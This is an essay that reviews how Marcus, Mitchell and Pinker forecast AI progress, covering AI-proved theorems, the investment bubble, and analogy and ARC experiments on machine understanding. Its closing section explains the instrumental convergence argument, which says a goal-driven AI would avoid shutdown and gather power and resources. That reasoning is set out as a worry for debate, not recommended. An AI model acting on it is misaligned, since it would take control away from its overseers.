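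The proofs are harder for Marcus to explain this way. Lean can check whether a step follows from the previous ones, but it can't identify which step is worth trying. Lean had existed since 2013, and the difference by 2026 was the neural network that proposed the steps. Models can also do serious mathematics without Lean. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said that its models found their proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026 and translated it into Lean the next day.

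However, Lean may have mattered more during training. It can grade millions of attempted proofs without human graders, which gives a network excellent feedback to learn from, and Marcus could fairly count that as a contribution from symbolic AI.

Whether this makes Marcus right depends on what "neurosymbolic" means. In 2022 he counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it used conventional search, and by that standard a model that calls Lean or a code interpreter is a hybrid too. He has not loosened the definition to suit the results. But his forecasts about GPT-4 called for "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and models of the world "at their very core", and a network with a code interpreter attached has no such core. Marcus also expected symbols to make up for what networks could not learn, but networks have learned to use symbols themselves. Current models write most of their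 own programs, whereas engineers wrote AlphaGo's search by hand.

### A step toward AGI, or only mathematics

Marcus (2026) commented in haste the day after OpenAI's release of 6 October, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*. He wrote that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or might be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data (machine-made training examples) "with no generality whatsoever". He thought OpenAI had revealed too little for anyone to know which. It had not described the model's design, training or procedure, or reported how often the system failed.

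This answer was more open than his critics might have expected, and the complaint about secrecy is fair. A checked proof is true whether the system solved most of the problems it tried or one in a thousand, but the success rate matters a lot for predicting what the system will do next.

He was more definite about the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but explained why it did not mean AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus doubted that current AI could have done it alone. As far as he knew, the 250,000-page proof introduced no new technique. It relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people had built over several years. Biology and business have nothing comparable. He compared the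 event to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which astonished people but changed very little.

His point about human guidance applies to this proof better than to others. According to Live Science, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours finding their solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. On new techniques, Aaronson quoted the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns what problems are hard to solve even approximately, contains a completely new construction. The comparison with Deep Blue is also strained, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software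 and draft letters.

The argument about checking is much better. Kruer calls pure mathematics the best possible case for AI agents, because a theorem's statement already defines success exactly and Lean can confirm it. Most jobs have no such definition, and writing one takes someone who knows both the field and how to write specifications. It can also take more work than doing the job by hand. Kruer says that a typical chip project employs about three times as many engineers to specify and test the design as to produce it. Without a specification, people have to check everything the machine produces, which limits the benefit of its speed.

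Kruer also concedes, as Marcus would not have in 2022, that AI companies now have a general recipe for teaching models almost any specific task that has a clear measure of success. If so, the main obstacle is now how well people can say what they want, rather than what neural networks can learn.

Progress has also continued on tasks that are hard to check. The Remote Labor Index includes work such as architectural drawings and animated advertisements, and no proof checker can tell whether a client should accept them. Scores on the index rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. Both findings suggest that the new abilities are fairly general, though outside mathematics they are less impressive and much less dependable.

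### The bubble

Marcus first based his financial forecast on customer demand. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, in August 2023, he noted that investors were counting on trillion-dollar markets while the industry's revenue was rumored to be in the hundreds of millions. He expected programmers to keep paying for generative AI, but thought hallucinations might soon discourage other customers. If nobody fixed those, he wrote, "the bubble could easily burst". He soon added that all the companies were using similar methods and data, so none would have a moat, a lasting technical advantage, and price wars would wipe out the profits.

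Marcus's argument about competition has held up well. He told Chanos that no company now keeps the lead for more than two weeks, and that the price of a token, the small piece of text companies charge by, had fallen by three or four orders of magnitude in two or three years. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* (October 2026), he blamed Chinese open-weight models for the latest price wars and noted that OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public until 2027. WeWork was an office-rental company whose valuation collapsed in 2019 when investors examined its accounts closely.

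Marcus's argument about customers has not held up. Businesses bought generative AI even though it still hallucinated, either because they found uses that tolerate mistakes or because they were afraid of being left behind. In October Marcus mentioned doubts about OpenAI's revenue projections, and the report he linked to put the shortfall at $20 billion. A company can miss by that much only if people expected far more revenue than the few hundred million dollars of 2023.

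On 13 November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus wrote that over six months shares had fallen 29 percent at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, 35 percent at Oracle, and 54 percent at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. He admitted that he had not got everything right, since inflated valuations had "persisted a *lot* longer than I expected". Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, he wrote that the bubble seemed to have finally popped.

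The next day Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua. Its shares could still fall after a strong quarter because their price depends on what investors think customers will buy for years to come. Marcus's explanation is that Nvidia had been acting as the industry's bank, investing in companies that then bought its chips. Colette Kress had just become interim chief executive, replacing Jensen Huang, and The Wall Street Journal expected her to rein in such deals. If she does, Nvidia may lose some of those sales. Even so, the doubling of its sales hardly supports the claim that the technology was a dud.

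The falls are also weak evidence for the reasons Marcus gave in 2023. He attributed them partly to the upheaval at Nvidia and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, neither of which has anything to do with hallucinations. Prices had also been very high before they fell. Marcus thought Anthropic, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion, which is still about fifty times the $29 billion he had doubted OpenAI could justify in 2023.

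A crash would not show that Marcus was right about the technology, either. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet kept growing. LLMs could be as useful as their makers say and still earn them very little, if competition passes the benefit on to customers. Marcus's argument about moats implies roughly that outcome, whether or not deep learning hits a wall.

Profits would be better evidence than share prices. Marcus says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter in which Anthropic benefited from heavy subsidies. Chanos, a short seller who profits when shares fall, made a forecast that is easier to check than most of Marcus's. He said that the large cloud companies' returns on new investment peaked in 2024, and that if the decline continues, even the best placed of them will earn less than its cost of capital by mid-2027.

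## Mitchell on whether language models understand

Mitchell has been at least as interested in what AI's successes mean as in its failures, which were the subject of Marcus's forecasts. A model could get the same score on a reading test by understanding the passage or by finding a pattern in the questions that gives the answers away. Since 2022 she has written about this problem and run experiments to try to distinguish the two. Her early experiments suggested that language models could not apply a simple idea in unfamiliar settings as people do. That was largely true of the models she tested, but by late 2026 the best models had nearly perfect scores on a puzzle of the same kind.

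### The two camps

Mitchell and David Krakauer, an evolutionary biologist and president of the Santa Fe Institute, described a field evenly divided over whether language models understand language in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023). They submitted the paper seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It cites a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51 percent said it could and 49 percent said it could not.

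Researchers who thought that LLMs understood, or soon would, pointed mainly to the models' performance. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM did well on standard tests of language understanding, sometimes better than people, and models kept improving as they got larger. Some researchers also argued that if a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and ideas, a model could learn much of it from text alone.

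Their opponents replied that a machine trained on text learns the form of language without its meaning. People know what a tickle is because they have bodies, whereas an LLM can only connect the word to other words. One scholar compared LLMs to libraries, which hold a great deal of knowledge but understand none of it. People also tend to see a mind in anything that talks. Researchers call this the Eliza effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that some users believed understood them.

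Mitchell and Krakauer were most concerned with the quality of the evidence. They described a test in which a program reads a short argument and chooses which of two statements fits it. BERT, an early language model from Google, did almost as well as people. Other researchers then noticed that words such as "not" often gave away the correct statement, and when they rewrote the test so that those words no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance. Mitchell and Krakauer warned that much larger models could find patterns too subtle for people to notice, so a test that works well for people might be worthless for machines.

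In their view, human understanding relies on concepts, which are mental models of things and of what causes what. Concepts let people learn from a few examples, imagine how events could have gone differently, and explain themselves to others. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that the LLMs of the time showed only a few signs of these abilities.

Mitchell and David Krakauer left open the possibility that machines could understand. They suggested that there may be several kinds of understanding, each suited to different problems, as species are suited to different environments. A system that draws on an enormous number of correlations might do best where people have written down a great deal, and a human mind where there is little data but the causes are clear. They also asked whether a machine's methods should still be called "shortcuts" if they did everything that human understanding does.

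This is a sensible way to avoid arguing over one word, but people who rely on a machine still need to know when its kind of understanding will fail, and only experiments can show that.

### One puzzle in two alphabets

Hofstadter devised a kind of puzzle that suits such experiments because it requires almost no knowledge, and the analogy-making program that Mitchell worked on as Hofstadter's student was built around it. One example uses the ordinary alphabet:

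a b c d → a b c e

i j k l → ?

Most people answer i j k m. They see that only the last letter of the first string has changed, to the next letter of the alphabet. Doing the same to i j k l turns the l into m. The rule "replace the last letter with e" also fits the puzzle and gives i j k e, but most people prefer the rule that uses alphabetical order.

Now suppose that someone has shuffled the alphabet. It begins x y l k w b f z t n, and its last six letters are p d i c s e. The puzzle becomes:

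b f z t → b f z n

p d i c → ?

The letters b, f, z and t are consecutive in the new alphabet, and n comes after t, so the last letter has again changed to the next one. The letters p, d, i and c are also consecutive, and s comes after c, so the answer is p d i s. Someone who used the ordinary alphabet by mistake would write p d i d.

The second puzzle takes longer but needs no new idea. The ordinary alphabet appears countless times on the internet, and this shuffled one hardly at all. A solver that gets only the first puzzle right has therefore probably learned something about a, b and c rather than about what "next" means. Wu and colleagues had used the same logic in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) to test models on programming, drawing and other tasks under altered rules. The models did better than chance but worse than under the usual rules.

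Failure on the shuffled alphabet would not prove that a solver doesn't understand "next", though. The solver also has to find its place in an unfamiliar list, and it might be bad at that.

### People and GPT models on altered puzzles

In 2023 three psychologists, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students at letter-string puzzles and several other kinds of analogy. They concluded that the model had developed the ability to reason by analogy without being trained to do so.

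In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Mitchell and the computer scientist Martha Lewis tested whether that ability would survive a change of alphabet. They gave 14 puzzles each to 136 people recruited online, and the same kinds of puzzle to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some puzzles used the ordinary alphabet. Others used alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, or a list of symbols instead of letters, and the solver could always see the new order.

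People averaged 75 percent, and the number of letters moved made little difference to their scores. GPT-3 averaged 49 percent, GPT-4 45 percent and GPT-3.5 35 percent. All three did worse as the alphabet became less familiar, and worst with symbols. In a sample, 39 percent of people's wrong answers followed some other sensible rule, such as the one that gives i j k e, compared with 22 percent of GPT-4's.

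A larger study that November, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), added two other kinds of problem from the psychologists' work. In a digit matrix, the solver works out the pattern in a grid of numbers and fills in the blank. In a story problem, the solver reads a story and chooses which of two others has the same chain of cause and effect. Lewis and Mitchell altered both kinds of problem in ways that should not matter to anyone who understands them.

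| Alteration | People before | People after | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix: blank moved from the bottom-right corner | 72% | 77% | 81% | 48% |
| Matrix: symbols instead of digits | 72% | 70% | 81% | 79% |
| Stories: correct answer listed second instead of first | 78% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| Stories: correct answer reworded | 78% | 70% | 86% | 72% |

Moving the blank produced the most revealing result. GPT-4 beat people on the original matrices and could identify where the blank was, yet its accuracy fell by two-fifths when the blank was in an unusual position. The story results are weaker evidence because there were only 18 stories. The symbols in the second row made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, so it had not simply memorized sequences of digits.

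People had a different weakness. Their average score fell from 75 to 36 percent, close to GPT-3's 33, when a letter puzzle needed one more step, such as applying a pattern from letters to numbers. The difference between people and machines was clearest on easy puzzles.

In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Stevenson, Mitchell and two colleagues gave analogy puzzles easy enough for young children to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The puzzles used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet or an invented list of ten symbols. The children and adults could transfer what they knew to the unfamiliar alphabet and symbols, but the models had trouble.

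### Analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered another explanation for the failures on shuffled alphabets. They argued that solving such a puzzle requires counting to find each letter's position in the list, and language models were known to count badly. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8 percent of the time.

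To separate counting from analogy, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. In the puzzle above, it could look up b, f, z and t and find that they are letters 6, 7, 8 and 9. The change from t to n is then a change from 9 to 10. The letters p, d, i and c are 21 to 24, so the last one becomes letter 25, which is s. The researchers had not told GPT-4 to turn letters into numbers. With programs, it did about as well as people. Without them it got 21.7 percent right, and the programming version got 22.5 percent when told not to write code.

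Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) also checked whether GPT-4 had seen the answers before. In the preprint of their paper, they reported that it did equally well with a shuffled alphabet they had just made up. GPT-4's failures also fit their explanation. On one type of puzzle, it got nine out of ten wrong because it assumed that the gap between two letters was one instead of using a program to measure it.

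Lewis and Mitchell disagreed that the puzzle requires counting. They argued that a person can see that n follows t in an altered alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They had also asked GPT-4 directly which letter came next in each altered alphabet, and it was almost always right.

However, the puzzle requires a slightly different skill. GPT-4 could name the letter after t, but in the puzzle t changes to n, and the solver has to notice that n is the next letter. The 10.8 percent result suggests that GPT-4 often could not recognize such a relation. Once a program supplied the positions, GPT-4 found the rule and applied it without help. That is good evidence that it could reason about new strings, and it supports the psychologists' account of these failures.

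Their experiment has a weakness, which they discuss. The shuffled alphabet was meant to be unfamiliar, and turning its letters into numbers replaces it with a very familiar sequence. They reply that people also solve hard problems by restating them in familiar terms, which is true, and GPT-4 produced the restatement itself. But difficulty with counting does not explain why moving a blank in a matrix mattered so much, or why GPT-4 tended to choose whichever story came first. Lewis and Mitchell were therefore right that these models were brittle, even if the shuffled alphabet was not the best demonstration.

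### The same puzzles in 2026

All of these results are now out of date, because they concern models from before 2025. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the psychologists' shuffled-alphabet puzzles to five recent models. Half of the 1,200 puzzles involved letters next to each other in the shuffled alphabet, and the other half involved letters two places apart, which people find harder.

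OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, got 99 percent of the first kind right and 97 percent of the second, on which people in the earlier study had averaged 51.5 percent. Lewis and Mitchell had written that a solver with robust abilities should do about as well on altered puzzles as on ordinary ones, and GPT-5.4 passed that part of their test by getting 99 percent right with a shuffled alphabet.

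Other models did not do as well. Of two models from Chinese companies, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 scored 91 and 85 percent, while Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored 59 and 30 percent, well below people. A small model from Alibaba could do most of the tasks, but when the letters were two places apart, it corrected an out-of-order letter only 3 percent of the time. These results vary too much to support a claim that language models in general can or cannot do this.

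Long and colleagues warned against treating a high score as proof of general reasoning. They used only one shuffled alphabet, the one in the example above, which had been on the internet since 2023. The puzzle was supposed to be unlike anything in a model's training data, and that may no longer be true. Memorization is unlikely to fully explain a high score, since GLM-5.3 had as much time to encounter the alphabet and still failed. But repeating the test with a hundred new alphabets would take very little effort and give a far more convincing result.

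### Right answers and wrong rules

Mitchell's other main test uses pictures. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Many researchers treat a good ARC score as a sign of humanlike intelligence.

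In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) set out to test whether a solver had grasped an idea or merely got one puzzle right. They chose 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and wrote ten puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tests. They deliberately kept the tests easy for people. Someone who understands "inside" should be able to solve all the puzzles about it, whatever the shapes and colors.

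In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) tested GPT-4 on abstract reasoning puzzles. People solved 91 percent of the puzzles when they had three guesses. GPT-4 solved about a third, even with fuller instructions and a worked example. On 48 of the simplest puzzles, GPT-4 solved about two-thirds when it received the grids as text, while GPT-4V, a version that could process images, solved about a quarter.

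In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored between 76 and 88 percent on ARC itself, depending on how much computing it used. That month Mitchell published a newsletter post titled "Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?"

Her group answered the following October in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). They gave the 480 ConceptARC tests to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for the finished grid and the rule in plain words. Team members then sorted the rules by whether they used the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or were wrong.

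In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. A person wrote almost exactly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by color, and remove the first two. Colors have no order, but the text version of the puzzle gives each color a code number, and Gemini used those numbers to break ties. Its rule happened to fit all the examples, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

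In another puzzle, the solver sees a row of colors and has to give the middle one. Claude found the least common color codes, put them in numerical order and took the second. This produced the right answer, though the method has nothing to do with which color is in the middle.

With text grids, o3 got 77 percent right, slightly more than the 73 percent people got with a single guess. But when o3 could also run programs, about 27 percent of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for people. People more often mentioned objects and shapes in their rules, while the models more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers.

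Beger and colleagues could not be certain that a model had used the rule it stated, but in more than 90 percent of the cases they checked, the finished grid matched the rule. Other problems make the comparison with people less exact. The people saw pictures, so they could not have been tempted by color codes. Also, about 19 percent of the rules that went with people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been shortcuts, the human figure would have been about 26 percent instead of 7, nearly the same as o3's 27. That is very unlikely, but the true gap may be smaller than the reported one.

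The study also found that most of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule. When the models received images instead of text, their scores fell sharply, but those scores understated their abilities. With images and programming tools, o3 produced a correct grid for only 29 percent of the tests but stated the intended rule for 40 percent, so it often found the rule but applied it incorrectly. Scores alone can therefore overstate or understate a model's abilities.

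### Why a high score may not settle it

Mitchell and her colleagues distinguish performance, which a test measures, from competence, the ability the test is supposed to reveal. A student who has memorized a textbook solution can perform well without competence, and changing the problem slightly will expose the lack of it.

In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an interview Quanta Magazine published in August 2026, Mitchell illustrated this with Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans began to fail when a psychologist kept him from seeing the questioner. The horse had been watching people's faces, which changed when he reached the right number. A modern equivalent was an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams and could still answer them when researchers removed the diagrams.

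Shortcuts are a problem when conditions change. Gemini's rule about color codes would give different answers if somebody renumbered the colors, even though the picture would be the same. Preliminary tests by Mitchell's group suggested that models had also become too dependent on the usual numbering in ARC and its successor, ARC-AGI-2. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the puzzles solved, but it does if a company takes the score as a sign that a robot will know which objects are inside a box.

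A related difficulty is contamination. A model's training data may include the test questions, and companies seldom say what that data contains. ConceptARC has been public since 2023. To avoid this problem, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles about the same 16 ideas. They made 1,600 puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best of the eight open-weight language models they tried, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. It did well on puzzles about centers and badly on those that involve counting or ordering.

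Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues treat that as a sign of inconsistency, which it is, but the result is also better than it looks. A model with 63 percent accuracy whose mistakes fell at random would get ten grids in a row right only about 1 percent of the time. Even a careful person who got one grid in ten wrong on average would have a perfect record on only about 35 percent of the puzzles. So the models seem to have worked out some of the rules fully. The study left out the strongest closed models, which were by then doing well on ARC-AGI-3.

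Mitchell's third argument is that tests designed for people can mislead when given to AI, because AI's abilities are uneven. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually also interview a client, but an AI system that passes may lack such related skills. Mitchell (2025), in *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, a lecture at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, said that AI systems had outperformed people on many such tests but still struggled with real tasks in ways that people do not. She recommended the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who also cannot explain themselves and may not have the combination of abilities usual in human adults.

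This argument is strong against exam scores but weaker against tests of actual work, such as the Remote Labor Index, because a client can accept a finished drawing without inferring anything from an exam. Mitchell would still point out that a job is more than a series of projects.

Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that any test might contain hidden patterns that let a large model score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. If so, no score could count in a model's favor, and a skeptic could dismiss each new success as another shortcut. Mitchell avoids this problem in her own experiments by specifying in advance what a shortcut would look like and then testing for it. When a model passes, as GPT-5.4 did with the shuffled alphabet, a shortcut should seem less likely, and less likely still if the model also states the right rule and solves new versions of the puzzle. At some point, the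 claim that the model doesn't really understand would no longer predict any failure.

### What Mitchell has changed her mind about

In 2019 Mitchell expected little from scaling. She now says training on huge amounts of human language and images has taken AI much further than she expected. "I never would've dreamed it", she told Quanta Magazine.

She has also become less willing to give a yes or no answer. When asked what would count as evidence that a machine understands, she said that the word "understand" has many meanings, and that a philosopher visiting her institute had counted 25. Her group has been studying how a system can understand in one respect and not in another. For example, a chatbot may write a coherent short story and then give strange answers to questions about it. She suggested that deep understanding might simply be understanding in many respects. In her paper with Krakauer,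 she had already raised the possibility of several kinds of understanding, but she also said plainly that the models lacked the abilities on which human understanding depends.

*Machine understanding* (2026), a journal article by other researchers, takes a similar approach. It treats understanding as a relation between a particular system and a particular thing, so anyone who claims a machine understands should say which machine, what it understands, and in what way. By that standard, "LLMs understand" is hardly a claim until it is narrowed to something people can test, such as "GPT-5.4 understands what comes next in a list."

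Mitchell's comments on mathematics show that her view has changed, but only to a point. She told Quanta that an AI system had been creative in solving an old geometry problem by combining two branches of mathematics that nobody had thought to combine. But she did not think this was much evidence about AI in other fields, and like Marcus, she compared it to Deep Blue's victory at chess. She also mentioned a 1970s program that combined mathematical ideas almost blindly and produced hundreds of useless results for every good one, and she wondered how many wrong paths the new system had tried. The much larger results of that autumn, which came after she spoke, make the comparison with the old program less plausible, but they do not show that the same ability extends to work in which nobody can check the answer.

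Mitchell's view of evidence has hardly changed. In a 2026 article on six principles for testing machines, she tells researchers to distrust their own tendency to see minds in machines, run control experiments, vary the questions, investigate why a system gets its results, separate performance from competence, and learn from failures. She still objects to dividing intelligence into tasks, a habit that the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the "tyranny of tasks". Her example was Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists, which Marcus had used to open his essay about the wall. Ten years after the prediction, she said, there was a shortage of radiologists.

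Mitchell most hopes for a way to look inside the models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers in a neural network do, much as neuroscientists study a brain. If they succeed, nobody will need to guess from test scores whether a model used a concept or a shortcut.

Mondorf and colleagues took a small step in that direction by examining how models represented the new ConceptARC puzzles internally. Puzzles with the same operation, such as recoloring, removing or moving an object, had similar representations even when the shapes and rules were very different. That is hard to explain if the models were only matching surface details. But the puzzles did not group nearly as well by the ideas Mitchell's team had built the test around, such as inside and outside. The models had organized the puzzles by abstractions, but mostly not the ones people had in mind,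 which is roughly what Mitchell and Krakauer had meant by another kind of understanding.

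## Steven Pinker's later statements on AI danger

Pinker commented on language models in blog posts, interviews and magazine essays. Since 2022 he has changed his mind a good deal about what the models can do, but very little about whether AI might destroy humanity.

### What he conceded about language models

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), posted in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's reply and Pinker's answer. Pinker admitted that large neural networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. But he doubted that bigger ones would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis kept finding. He thought the networks lacked a model of the world, and that training on more text could at best compensate for that lack. He added that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show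 how well it could fake one.

In Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker said he had feared that ChatGPT would ruin the lecture with which he had opened his introductory psychology course for 25 years, which showed that AI lacked common sense. But when he asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon, it replied that it had no information about noon, so he could use the lecture for another year. He expected such systems to improve, but not exponentially. Since then, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, has doubled every few months. That growth is exponential, but task length is not a general measure of intelligence.

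Pinker made his largest concession that December in a Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023). The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that nobody could master a grammar just by learning statistical patterns, and Pinker, who wrote *The Language Instinct*, said he too would have thought it unlikely. Yet ChatGPT distinguished "Tex is eager to please", in which Tex does the pleasing, from "Tex is easy to please", in which other people do. Pinker now considered it a stretch to deny that such models were intelligent in some way.

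Pinker did not accept that language models learn as children do. A child would need about 30,000 years of listening to hear as much language as the models train on, and children work out what speakers mean from the things being discussed, such as toys, food and bedtimes. He also expected the models to keep inventing facts, because they store which words tend to occur together rather than what happened. For example, ChatGPT had told him that his doctoral supervisor was Stephen Jay Gould, a paleontologist and intellectual adversary with whom he had never studied.

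### One intelligence or many

Pinker's case against AI doom begins with his definition of intelligence, which he gave Aaronson as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy can be clever for a team that wants to win but stupid for one trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that engineers will therefore build better and better gadgets but never a superintelligence.

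Andrew Gauthier, one of Aaronson's readers, pointed out that the same player can think up strategies for both sets of rules and also drive a car. That breadth is roughly what people mean by general intelligence, and Pinker's definition doesn't rule it out.

A month later, Pinker and Aaronson argued about IQ. Pinker defends IQ tests as a measure of differences among people, so Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin asked why the scale could not continue past the smartest human. Pinker answered that IQ resembles a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars, which does not explain how engines work. He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but no real physiology provides.

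In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson (2022) asked whether Pinker thought superintelligence was incoherent, like a square circle, or coherent but physically impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. If Pinker meant only that it was physically impossible, Aaronson argued, he needed a reason to think the human brain is near the limit. Aaronson gave reasons to doubt this: the brain's size had to fit the birth canal, it runs on very little energy, and it did not evolve to do algebraic number theory. In the Harvard Gazette interview seven months later, Pinker repeated both claims in the same answer without choosing between them, calling AGI "incoherent" and saying that imagining Superman's powers does not make them physically realizable.

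In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued that the worry does not require a definition of intelligence. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the common-sense meaning, and that if later models keep improving in the same way, one will eventually surpass humans. He added that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training. This is compatible with Mitchell's point about jagged intelligence, since a model's abilities can be uneven while nearly all of them improve from one generation to the next.

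Alexander also listed Pinker's failed expectations, including the doubt about blunders in 2022 and the story of Mabel. Alexander overstated the case by suggesting that Pinker found any further progress implausible, since Pinker had told the Gazette that the models would improve. Pinker's surprise was not unusual either. In a comment quoted in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), Aaronson conceded that he had "utterly failed" to predict the deep-learning revolution. But someone whose forecasts have repeatedly erred in one direction has reason to be less confident about the next one, and that includes Pinker's forecast that AI will probably always exceed people at some tasks and not at others.

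### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson offered an example of superintelligence that he thought nobody could call incoherent: a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Thousands of such simulations of Einstein and other great minds would soon be doing most of the world's important thinking.

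Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant at everything. Einstein thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and a faster Einstein would just have said so sooner. Pinker also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If every added component doubles the number of theories, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more components in the same time.

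Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". By assumption, the simulation already has Einstein's talent for finding the right theories among the wrong ones before it is sped up. Pinker's argument works better against a fast but ordinary mind. Davis made that point in the same discussion, suggesting that a mediocre physicist of 1910, sped up a thousandfold, would produce thousands of mediocre papers. He also doubted that anyone could know how much more a faster Einstein would have discovered after general relativity.

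Pinker's best answer was that particle accelerator experiments and clinical trials run at their own pace, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". This limit is looser than it sounds. Another reader, Mateus Araújo, argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity existed by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have found it 43 years early. Some work also hardly depends on slow experiments. Aaronson had predicted that by the end of the decade people would know whether larger models could produce original mathematical proofs. The answer came early, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to 76,000 lines. Someone breaking into a computer also learns at once whether an attempt has worked. Pinker's limit is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will cure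 cancer overnight, but not that it could become very good at hacking.

### Does intelligence bring a drive for power?

Pinker has hardly changed the argument about motivation that he made in 2018. In 2022 he warned against imagining that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". In 2023 he told Quillette that the goals engineers program into a machine need not include staying in power, or even staying alive.

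Few people who worry about power-seeking AI would disagree. Their worry, which Russell had already raised in reply to Pinker, is that a machine would seek power as a means to a goal it was given, such as maximizing a company's profits over the next ten years. They call this instrumental convergence.

1. The system cannot do so if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal.
2. It can do more with more money, computing power and access to other systems.
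3. If it plans well enough to recognize this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down and to gather resources, though it values neither for its own sake.

The same reasoning applies to curing diseases or proving theorems. John Lawrence Aspden, who also commented on the 2022 debate, agreed with Pinker that a tool would not develop a lust for domination, but said that even an altruist who wanted to end poverty would find it easier as dictator of the world. Aaronson gave the example of the 900 or more animal species that humans have driven to extinction, mostly because the animals were in the way or nobody cared enough to protect them.

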